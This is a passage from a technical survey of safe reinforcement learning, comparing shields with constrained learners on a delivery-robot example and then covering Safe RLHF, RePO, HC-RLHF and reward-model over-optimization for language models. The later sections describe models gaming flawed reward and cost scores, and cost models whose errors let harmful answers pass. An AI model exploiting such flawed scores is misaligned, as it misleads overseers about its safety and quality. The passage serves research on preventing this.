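Another approach builds the shield from accidents. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, store each catastrophic state-action pair in a table and block it from then on, so no robot that shares the table repeats the mistake. In a small test environment, their learner had fewer catastrophes and higher returns than ordinary PPO and several safe learning methods.

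Shperberg and colleagues assume that states are discrete, that the list of mistakes fits in memory, and that the learner receives a correct label for each catastrophic action. They acknowledge that the last assumption is strong, because the mistake may come long before the accident, and suggest that a simulator or accident investigators could trace the cause. Random outcomes are also a problem, because if the delivery robot treated every crash as proof of a mistake, it would eventually block both roads and stay at the depot, like Heger's worst-case learner.

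*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) combines a shield with a model that improves during training. The designer specifies which transitions are possible, and the algorithm uses the learner's experience to estimate a range for each transition's probability. The shield assumes the least favorable values in those ranges and permits actions with at most a 5% risk within the lookahead. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. By default, the algorithm recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

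A cautious shield can prevent the learner from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let exploratory actions, which make up 5% of the total, ignore the shield, though this gives up safety during training. Without this exception, the learner missed better routes in two of their five test environments.

The delivery robot shows how much data this can take. One of the tested methods for computing the ranges uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an estimate from $n$ trials by $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ with confidence $1-\delta$. To show with 90% confidence that the long road's risk is below 2% when the measured rate is 0.5%, the robot needs about 6,700 trips there. If it takes the long road only when exploring, on one trip in 60, it needs about 400,000 trips in total and crashes about 370 times across the two roads. Hoeffding's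 inequality requires more data than necessary when events are rare. The paper's default method needs less data but has no statistical guarantee.

Two of the environments show how much the lookahead matters. In "crossroads", the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one, each 100 steps long. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well without falling in. These are averages for the final policies over 100 runs:

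| Lookahead, steps | Crossroads reward | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Gravity reward | Gravity, unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

An unshielded learner also had 40.1% unsafe episodes at the crossroads, so looking ahead 75 steps or fewer did not improve safety there. In gravity, a learner whose shield had the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86, with 4.5% unsafe episodes. With the adaptive shield looking ahead 100 steps, the learner was about as safe but earned less than half as much, which is roughly the reward lost by having to learn the probabilities. In a third environment, where an aircraft must avoid another plane, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe despite the 5% setting. In most of those states,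 the shield found no action that met its limit and had to use its fallback.

### A cautious policy in reserve

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, published in January 2026, replace the list of possible transitions with a policy that is already safe but performs poorly. Such a policy can come from a simulator or from old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learned policy act at step $t$ only if

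$$\sum_{\tau<t} \gamma^{\tau} c_\tau + \gamma^t\, \bar{Q}_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The sum is the cost so far in the episode, and $d$ is the cost limit. $\bar{Q}_c$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum plus $\bar{Q}_c$ reaches $d$, the cautious policy takes over. With a limit of 0.02 and the long road as the cautious policy, the delivery robot would switch to the cautious policy every time the learned policy chose the short road.

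SOOPER builds a model of the world from real episodes and trains the learned policy in it. A simulated episode ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the learned policy receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there. The learned policy therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can do better on its own. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which leads it to collect useful data. As the uncertainty shrinks, handovers become rarer.

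Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode and performance approaches the best possible. The proof requires the cautious policy to meet the limit under every model that fits the initial knowledge. It also assumes smooth dynamics with known bounds, Gaussian noise, and a learned model whose error ranges contain the true dynamics. In practice, they estimate those ranges from the disagreement between several neural networks, and no proof covers these estimates.

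SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training on all five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five repetitions, the car earned roughly twice the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit during training. The guarantee covers the learned policy and the cautious one together, but not the learned policy alone, because it was never trained on what comes after a handover.

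### Taking the shield away

A designer may want to remove a shield after training, because it is too cautious or because the policy is easier to analyze without it. But training behind a shield provides no data on the results of the blocked actions. After the delivery robot trains behind the 2% shield, its estimate for the short road is still the initial value. If that value was 20, the robot takes the short road on its first trip without the shield.

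Carr and colleagues measured this effect in six grid worlds where the robot had only partial information. They trained a standard policy gradient method for 5,000 episodes, in some cases removing the shield after the first 1,000. They removed it either suddenly, by switching it off completely, or gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. During gradual removal, the learner occasionally took an action the shield would have blocked and received the resulting bad reward. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six tasks.

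| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

An episode can have at most one violation, and none can happen while the shield is fully on. After the sudden switch-off, the robots therefore failed in about 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes, compared with 63% for robots that never had a shield. Gradual removal avoided nearly all of these failures but did not restore the guarantee.

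The gradual method depends on a reward that penalizes what the shield used to block. In one task, a maze with traps, falling into a trap lost 1,000 points and reaching the exit earned 1,000. The delivery robot's original reward has no such penalty. If its owner phased out the shield, the robot would learn to take the short road, which has the higher average return. A penalty of 100 per crash would make the long road the best choice, and the robot would keep to it after the shield was gone.

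## Failures during training and after it under the two approaches

The delivery robot crashes on the long road once in 200 trips on average, so it needs about 4,000 trips to observe 20 crashes there. A crash rate estimated from 20 crashes is typically off by about 22%, which is one divided by the square root of 20. Halving that error takes 80 crashes and 16,000 trips. On the short road, 20 crashes take only 400 trips, but the same precision requires the same number of crashes. A learner without outside knowledge needs these crashes to estimate the rate that precisely, whatever its objective is.

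Showing that a risk is below some limit takes fewer crashes than measuring the risk. The 149-trip test for a 2% limit involves less than one crash on average if the robot takes the long road. Outside knowledge, such as an accident record or a model of the brakes, can reduce the number of crashes further, but somebody has to collect the record or build the model. A comparison of the two approaches therefore needs to measure failures while learning, failures of the final policy, return, and the knowledge that the designer supplies.

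### Measures that separate the two phases

Benchmarks usually report the average return and cost of the final policy. The common measure for training is the cost rate, the total cost of the run divided by the number of steps. *SHAPO* (2026), a method for safer policy updates, plots cost rate against return on navigation tasks and counts cumulative failures on walking tasks.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a cost rate treats a few long violations like many short ones. They propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC):

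$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the batch of episodes that the learner collects in one round, $l_\tau$ is the length of episode $\tau$, and $d_\tau$ is its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. In one of Eckel and colleagues' examples, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe run is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other. In episodes of 50 steps, those runs would score 0.16 and 0.06. They compute EMCC for each third of training, using only the worst 10% of batches.

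They tested five algorithms with three seeds each. The table shows three of them on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25:

| Task and method | Cost rate in training | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 74.7 |
| Circle, CPO | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 13.2 |
| Circle, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 182.4 |
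| Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 27.1 |
| Goal, CPO | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 42.6 |
| Goal, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 57.1 |

The algorithms rank differently during training than they do by final policy. On Goal, CPO had the lowest cost rate during training, but its final policy exceeded the limit by more than TRPO-Lagrangian's did. On Circle, SAC-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training, but its final policy had by far the highest cost. Its EMCC may be low partly because it collected one episode per batch on Circle, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 20, and the maximum over 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value for a single episode.

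A policy that has settled on unsafe behavior can also have a low EMCC. In Circle2D, a small test environment, the target lies inside a forbidden circle. On three of the four levels, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to take the shortest path through the forbidden area. This gave it the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the last third of training, although its final cost was about 9 against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

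Average cost per episode can be just as misleading, because a hopping robot that falls over early has little time to accumulate cost. In the first third of training on such a task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than another method but a higher EMCC (0.85 against 0.76), because its episodes were much shorter.

### Keeping every update safe

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the share of policies during training that meet the cost limit. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, should return a safe policy whenever the designer stops it. Let $C(\theta)$ be the expected cost minus its limit for a policy with parameters $\theta$, so that a safe policy has $C(\theta) \le 0$. Each new $\theta'$ has to satisfy

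$$\alpha h\,C(\theta) + \nabla C(\theta)^{\top}(\theta'-\theta) + \frac{1}{2h}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2 \le 0$$

If $h$ is small enough, the squared term covers the error of the linear prediction, so $C(\theta') \le (1-\alpha h)\,C(\theta)$. This is the rule of a control barrier function, applied to the policy's parameters instead of the robot's position. With $\alpha = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, one update can use up at most half of the remaining margin. The learner must estimate $C$ and its gradient from episodes, so the guarantee holds only with high probability and only if each update uses enough episodes.

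Mestres and colleagues compared RL-SGF with CPO and with a primal-dual method, which updates the policy and a multiplier together. A simulated robot had to reach a target past five obstacles. One version of the robot could move in any direction, and the other had to steer like a wheeled vehicle. The table gives the average return at the end of training, where values closer to zero are better, and the share of safe policies over the whole run:

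| Method | Free-moving robot, return | Safe policies | Wheeled robot, return | Safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

For the free-moving robot, these shares amount to about 1,100 unsafe policies out of 1,500 for the primal-dual method that starts at 0, and fewer than one per run for RL-SGF. RL-SGF also had the best return on both robots, so safety during training did not reduce performance here. However, the comparison used a simplified CPO that measures the size of an update by the change in parameters, not by the change in the policy's behavior.

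Mestres and colleagues also used outside knowledge for the free-moving robot. They built its starting policy by hand from the positions of the obstacles, so that it always steered away from them. They could not easily build a useful safe policy for the wheeled robot, so they started it from random parameters. RL-SGF and CPO recovered from that unsafe start much faster than the primal-dual method. A good objective can therefore preserve the safety a designer supplies or recover quickly from an unsafe start, but the safety of the first policies depends on the designer.

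A policy can also count as "safe" in this experiment and still collide often. The constraint limits an average, and by the paper's formula it allows collisions in up to half of the free-moving robot's episodes. For the wheeled robot, the formula gives no limit on the collision probability. Training used 100 episodes per update, or 150,000 in total for the free-moving robot. Over that many trips, a delivery robot that stayed on the long road would meet a 2% crash limit throughout and still crash about 750 times.

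### Shields against constrained learners

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) compares a shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The shield learns a model of the system and uses it to predict whether a simple backup controller could still return the system to a safe region after the learner's next action. If recovery is too uncertain, the backup controller takes over. The table shows results at the end of training for five of the ten tasks, with five seeds. Each cell gives the return, then the probability of staying safe.

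| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving at a target speed | 30.7, 1.000 | 152.0, 0.980 | 171.0, 0.811 |
| Mountain car | 91.3, 1.000 | −30.4, 0.995 | 73.2, 0.884 |
| Obstacle, harder placement | 22.9, 1.000 | 15.3, 0.939 | 34.2, 0.000 |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0, 1.000 | 22.9, 0.974 | 22.9, 0.000 |
| Hopper | 1,000, 1.000 | 1,005, 0.976 | 624, 0.000 |

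The shielded system was perfectly safe at the end of training on all ten tasks, while CPO was perfectly safe on two and PPO-Lagrangian on one. Goodall attributes the violations to constrained learners limiting only the expected cost. That explains CPO's small failure rates better than PPO-Lagrangian's large ones, because the limit was 0.01 and a policy that was unsafe in every episode far exceeded it. Goodall used a standard library with many default settings, so more careful tuning might have helped PPO-Lagrangian.

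The loss in return from shielding varied widely. On the road task, the shield did not reduce return. On the cart-pole task, the shielded system earned about a fifth of CPO's return, and CPO stayed safe 98% of the time. On Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot, though the robot still received the full 1,000 points for staying upright.

The shield also allowed constraint violations early in training, before its model was accurate. After training, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield, so the perfect scores are for the policy and shield together. The shield learns the dynamics from experience, but its backup controllers for cart-pole and Hopper came from linear approximations of the simulators' own dynamics, information that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian did not have.

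Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, supply a different kind of knowledge. Their learner drives through a simulated city by choosing options, which are ready-made behaviors such as driving right until the next intersection. Logical rules define unsafe moves, such as entering a square with a pedestrian. A critic learns how likely each option is to stay safe until it ends, and the shield multiplies the learner's probability of choosing the option by that estimate:

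$$\Pi^{+}(o \mid s) \propto P(\text{safe} \mid s,o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)$$

On a large map, the method had 83% fewer violations during training than PPO-Lagrangian with the same options, even though it was still learning the critic. On a smaller map, where the vehicle sometimes repeated its previous move by accident, the reduction was 80%. With a critic trained beforehand, violations fell almost to zero. That critic can learn from single moves recorded under any policy for choosing options, but someone has to collect those records before training starts.

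On the large map, learners that chose single moves never learned to reach the goal, with or without a one-step shield. Learners with options reached it even without a shield, so the options were what made the task learnable. The shield did make learning safer.

Tuning the multiplier could not close the gap. The table shows how PPO-Lagrangian fared on the large map with a cost limit of 0.05, averaged over three seeds:

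| Multiplier step size | Return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.608 | 828 |
| 0.02 | 0.602 | 773 |
| 0.05 | 0.094 | 339 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 211 |

A faster multiplier reduced violations mainly by discouraging the learner from attempting the task. Fixed penalties had the same problem. The learner never reached the goal with any of the six penalty sizes that Ascari and colleagues tried on this map.

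The method assumes correct rules and noise-free sensors. Reweighting would also do little for the delivery robot. If the robot chose evenly between the roads, the shield would lower its chance of taking the short road from 50% to only 48.8%, because the short road is safe 95% of the time. This kind of shield works best when the dangerous options nearly always end badly.

### A logical rule in the reward

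A rule can also be part of the objective, which blurs the line between the two approaches. In *System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023), an expert writes the rule in first-order logic, for example that the distance to every hazard must stay above some minimum. A learned model predicts the next state after each action, and the learner earns a reward of 1 if the predicted state satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. The rule is outside knowledge, but it works like a penalty because the learner can still take actions that break it.

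Barez and colleagues report these averages on Safety Gym, scaled so that 1 is the best value:

| Method | Return | Constraint satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| TRPO | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| System III | 0.75 | 0.95 |

System III appears to beat both constrained methods on safety and return, but the evidence is weak. The experiments used three seeds per environment, and the paper's results for PPO-Lagrangian are inconsistent. The summary gives 0.83 for satisfaction and 0.15 for return, but the results broken down by robot and by type of hazard average about 0.65 and 0.53. The other methods' figures do match.

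The paper also calls the satisfaction scores training metrics in one place and evaluation results in another, so they don't show whether training or the final policy became safer. On Safety Gym, System III ignored the environment's reward and learned only from the rule. The rule also described the goal, so System III's advantage could come as much from a more informative reward as from the logic.

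Random outcomes expose a further weakness if the delivery robot's model predicts only the most likely result of each trip. That result is a safe arrival on both roads, so both would earn the full bonus for obeying a no-crash rule, and the robot would still take the short road.

### Combining a shield with a changed objective

A designer can use outside knowledge to protect training and a changed objective to shape what the policy learns. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simple version of this. They compared three kinds of shield:

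- Action replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one.
- Action projection substitutes the closest safe action.
- Action masking offers the learner only safe actions in the first place.

The experiments used five learning algorithms, with ten seeds each, on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor flying in two dimensions. The designer supplied a model of the dynamics, bounds on the disturbances, and a set of states from which a safe action always exists.

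None of the three kinds of shield allowed a violation. The unshielded learners violated the safety requirement even after convergence, but they had no cost limit or penalty, so their violations are not evidence against constrained objectives. Replacement gave the best average return on the quadrotor and intervened least often. Projection chooses the closest safe action, which often leaves the system at the edge of the safe set, with few safe actions for the next step. Small numerical errors could also leave the projection step without a solution.

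Krasowski and colleagues then varied what the learner records after an intervention: its own proposed action, the safe action that replaced it, both, or its proposal with a penalty added to the reward. The penalty gave the highest return and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. The shielded learners also outperformed the average unshielded one. Recording the safe action helped with projection but harmed learning with replacement, especially for PPO, which assumes that its data come from its current policy.

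The delivery robot example shows why this penalty is useful. Suppose a shield sends the robot down the long road whenever it proposes the short one. Both proposals then lead to the same trip, so any penalty above zero teaches the robot to propose the long road. It learns this without crashing on the short road, whereas a penalty for crashes would have to exceed 78.4. The final policy then stays on the long road without the shield, as long as the designer doesn't resume training without it. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty might need more careful tuning in other tasks, or fail if the learner finds a way to exploit it.

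*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) discourages violations with a multiplier during training and corrects unsafe actions only at deployment. This suits training in a simulator, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that physical systems often need safeguards in both phases.

The race car of Wendl and colleagues, which has a cautious backup policy, is the best example of a combination on real equipment. In a further experiment, they trained the cautious policy on 25,000 recorded transitions, or about ten minutes of driving. The car then learned a nearly optimal policy and met its cost limit throughout. Ten minutes is little data, but the recordings came from a policy trained in simulation, which required building a simulator first. Wendl and colleagues also found that the amount of caution during learning needs tuning, because more caution reduces exploration.

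Does a combination give the best of both approaches? Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants every training policy to meet the 2% crash limit. The owner knows that the long road's crash probability is 0.5% and that the short road's is at most 10%, but not that it is really 5%. If $x$ is the share of trips on the short road, the shield has to enforce

$$0.10x + 0.005(1-x) \le 0.02, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad x \le 0.158$$

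The robot can now learn safely, but only 16% of its trips provide information about the short road. It needs about 2,530 trips to observe 20 crashes there, and it crashes about 11 times on the long road in the meantime. Without the shield, it could observe those 20 crashes in 400 trips. The shield keeps every policy within the limit by spreading the crashes over more trips, but the estimate still requires 20 of them.

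The return improves slowly too. With the initial 16% share of short trips, the robot earns about 6.53 per trip. After 20 crashes in 400 short trips, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the short road's crash probability is at most 7.3%. That permits a 22% share of short trips and a return of 6.75, still below the best policy's 7.15. Better knowledge at the start would help more than a better algorithm, because if the owner already knew that the crash probability was 5%, the robot could use the best policy from the first trip.

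*ProSh* (2025) has the same difficulty in a more general form. It shields a learner that has no model of its environment, and its guarantee during training depends only on the accuracy of a learned cost critic. It had far fewer violations than competing methods even early in training, but a critic that learns from experience still needs a source of information about rare failures.

The engineering effort depends mostly on the size of the system. In tests by Ascari and colleagues, learning the critic during training took 36% more computing time than PPO-Lagrangian on the large map and 73% more on the small one. Goodall reports that training runs typically took between several hours and a day, and that the shield's model requires heavy computation for systems with more than about 20 state variables. Krasowski and colleagues found that one step in their safety check requires too much computation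 for systems with many dimensions. PPO-Lagrangian needs only a cost signal and a limit, so it is much easier to apply to a large system that nobody can model well.

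## Cost limits in the training of large language and robot models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are large systems that nobody can model well. A designer can't list every answer such a model might give, let alone build a shield that recognizes the harmful ones in advance. Asking people to judge a sample of answers is much easier. Developers can train a network to imitate those judgments, use its output as a cost signal, and apply PPO-Lagrangian.

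The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model is the policy. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Crowdworkers compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

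$$\sigma\bigl(R(y_1)-R(y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer that scores 2 points higher than another therefore has an 88% chance of being preferred. PPO or a similar algorithm then trains the language model to earn high scores. Training usually also penalizes the KL divergence from the original model, because pursuing the score alone makes the text worse. The reward model scores only the finished answer, so one answer is like one trip by the delivery robot.

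A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm. If a user asks for advice on committing a crime, a complete answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so each crowdworker has to decide which matters more.

### Separate scores for help and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgments. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or harmful. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime.
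2. They rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
4. PPO-Lagrangian trains the language model to earn a high average reward while keeping its average cost within a limit.

For a pair of answers in which $y_w$ is the more harmful, the cost model $C$ minimizes

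$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\bigr) \;-\; \log\sigma\bigl(s_w\,C(y_w)\bigr) \;-\; \log\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(y_l)\bigr)$$

where $s$ is +1 for an answer that the crowdworkers labeled harmful and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model to rank the pair correctly. The other two place the boundary between safe and harmful at a cost of 0. A cost of 2 then means an estimated 88% chance that people would call the answer harmful, and a cost of −2 means 12%.

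Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they set a limit $d$ on the average cost instead, as in an ordinary CMDP.

The researchers ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions but often gave harmful answers. The limit $d$ was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Each round used new answers, new labels, and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, the researchers also looked for prompts that still drew harmful answers (red-teaming) and added them to the training data.

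Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses as in chess, was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means that people would prefer the final model's answers to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

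Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, the extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. Seven weights cover that range only coarsely, so a better fixed weight may exist. The models are small and old by today's standards, and the method covered only single questions, not whole conversations. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later applied the same alternating updates to models that also take images.

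### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

The delivery robot's average cost is its crash rate, but the average output of Dai and colleagues' cost model is not a harm rate. Very safe answers have large negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

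Through this compensation, a small improvement in one answer can offset a large increase in another's chance of being harmful. When an answer's cost falls from −5 to −15, its estimated chance of being harmful falls by less than one percentage point. That 10-point drop can offset a rise in another answer's cost from −5 to 5, which raises that answer's chance of being harmful from 0.7% to 99.3%. If the delivery robot recorded −0.1 for every safe trip and 1 for every crash, always taking the short road would have an average cost of −0.045, so a limit of 0 would no longer rule it out.

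Peng and colleagues also showed the problem in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make it safer. Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), removes the credit for very safe answers:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,y) - \lambda\max\bigl(0,\ C(x,y)\bigr)\bigr]$$

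Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the model's answer. The penalty on excess crash probability discussed earlier requires an estimate over many trips, but RePO can calculate its penalty from a single answer because the cost model scores each answer separately. RePO trains the model only for helpfulness on safe answers and adds the penalty on harmful ones. The weight $\lambda$ grows with every harmful answer and never falls, so Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable.

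The paper compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that learns directly from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of answers rated safe by the cost model and the share rated safe by GPT-4.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
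| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO had the highest share of safe answers for both models, according to both judges. It also slightly raised the average helpfulness score, while Safe RLHF lowered it. The Safe RLHF model based on Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, well below a limit of 0, but the cost model itself classified more than 9% of its answers as unsafe.

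RePO's objective guarantees in theory that every answer is safe, but only if the weight can grow without limit and training finds the best policy. In practice, the cost model rated 4% to 9% of answers unsafe after training, and GPT-4 rated 28% to 31% unsafe.

### A test before release

Neither Safe RLHF nor RePO checks the trained model on fresh data before returning it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a Seldonian test of the kind described earlier and applies it to the model's average cost on prompts held out from training.

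A model trained to sit exactly at the limit would usually fail this test, as the delivery robot's best policy did. HC-RLHF therefore trains with a margin:

$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \ \le\ \tau$$

The factor $K$ depends on the required confidence and on the sizes of the training batches and the test set. Chittepu and colleagues also multiply the usual statistical margins by 4 and 2, because training checks many candidate policies against the same data.

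The test can be quite precise. With 4,000 test prompts and a 10% tolerated error probability, the upper bound on the average cost is the measured average plus about 0.02 standard deviations. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, a model passes the test for a limit of 0 when its measured average is below about −0.2.

In 30 trials with a small model and 1,000 training prompts, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 9.5%, just under the tolerated 10%. However, the researchers drew the data sets by resampling, so the trials overlap. Every candidate also passed its test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test rejects unsafe models. The researchers also tried five limits, from 0 down to −12, once each with a larger model. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF met the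 three loosest.

The guarantee applies only to the average cost, so very safe answers can still offset harmful ones. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

HC-RLHF also trains its cost model only on comparisons, leaving out the two terms that set the boundary between safe and harmful answers at 0. Adding 5 to every cost would not change the comparisons, so they cannot determine where that boundary lies. A model that meets a cost limit of 0 could therefore still give many answers that people would label harmful.

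Other successors change how training or deployment enforces the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD compares whole distributions of costs rather than averages, as Safe RLHF does, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. That paper's method, LARA, leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

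### Limits on how far to trust a score

All of these methods optimize scores that only approximate what people want. Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that raising a reward model's score improves the text at first and then makes it worse. Signs of this over-optimization include wordy answers and invented facts that make the model sound like an expert. For convenience, Gao and colleagues measured true quality with a larger reward model instead of human judges.

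*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces the effect in an example with five possible outputs. The starting policy has a true reward of about 0.31. One flawed score is too high for some rare, poor outputs. Optimizing it raises the true reward to about 0.67, but further optimization lowers it to 0.40. Another flawed score is too high for the most common output, and optimizing it lowers the true reward from the start. One resulting policy has a score of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

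A limit can stop training before true quality declines. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the term "proxy point" for the score beyond which further increases lower true quality. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgment, they used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity.

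Each score's proxy point was found by training on that score alone and watching when quality began to fall. The best combination of the two scores differed from the two separate proxy points because the scores are correlated, so raising one also affects the other. A designer therefore can't always set each limit separately.

The constrained problem then reverses the usual roles of objective and constraint. In one version, the objective is to stay as close as possible to the original model, and each score must reach at least its proxy point. Once a score gets there, its multiplier can fall to zero, although the score may keep rising as a side effect of training on the other score. A stricter version requires each score to equal its proxy point, so the multiplier can push the score back down if it goes too high.

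Moskovitz and colleagues report better quality by their chosen measure. Finding the proxy points requires either many training runs or a search within a single run, and both need a trusted measure of quality. If that measure is another automatic score, as in their study, the result depends on how well the score matches human judgment. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried the method with a learned reward model and also found the proxy point by comparison with a more trusted model.

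### When the cost model is wrong

Over-optimization is more dangerous for a cost model than for a reward model, because a cost model's errors can make harmful behavior look permitted. Suppose the delivery robot relies on a learned crash detector that misses half of the crashes on the short road and none on the long road. The short road then appears to have a crash probability of 2.5%. With a limit of 2%, the multiplier correctly holds the measured crash rate at exactly 2% by having the robot take the short road on 75% of trips, but the true crash rate is 3.9%. More test trips wouldn't reveal the problem if the same detector counted the crashes.

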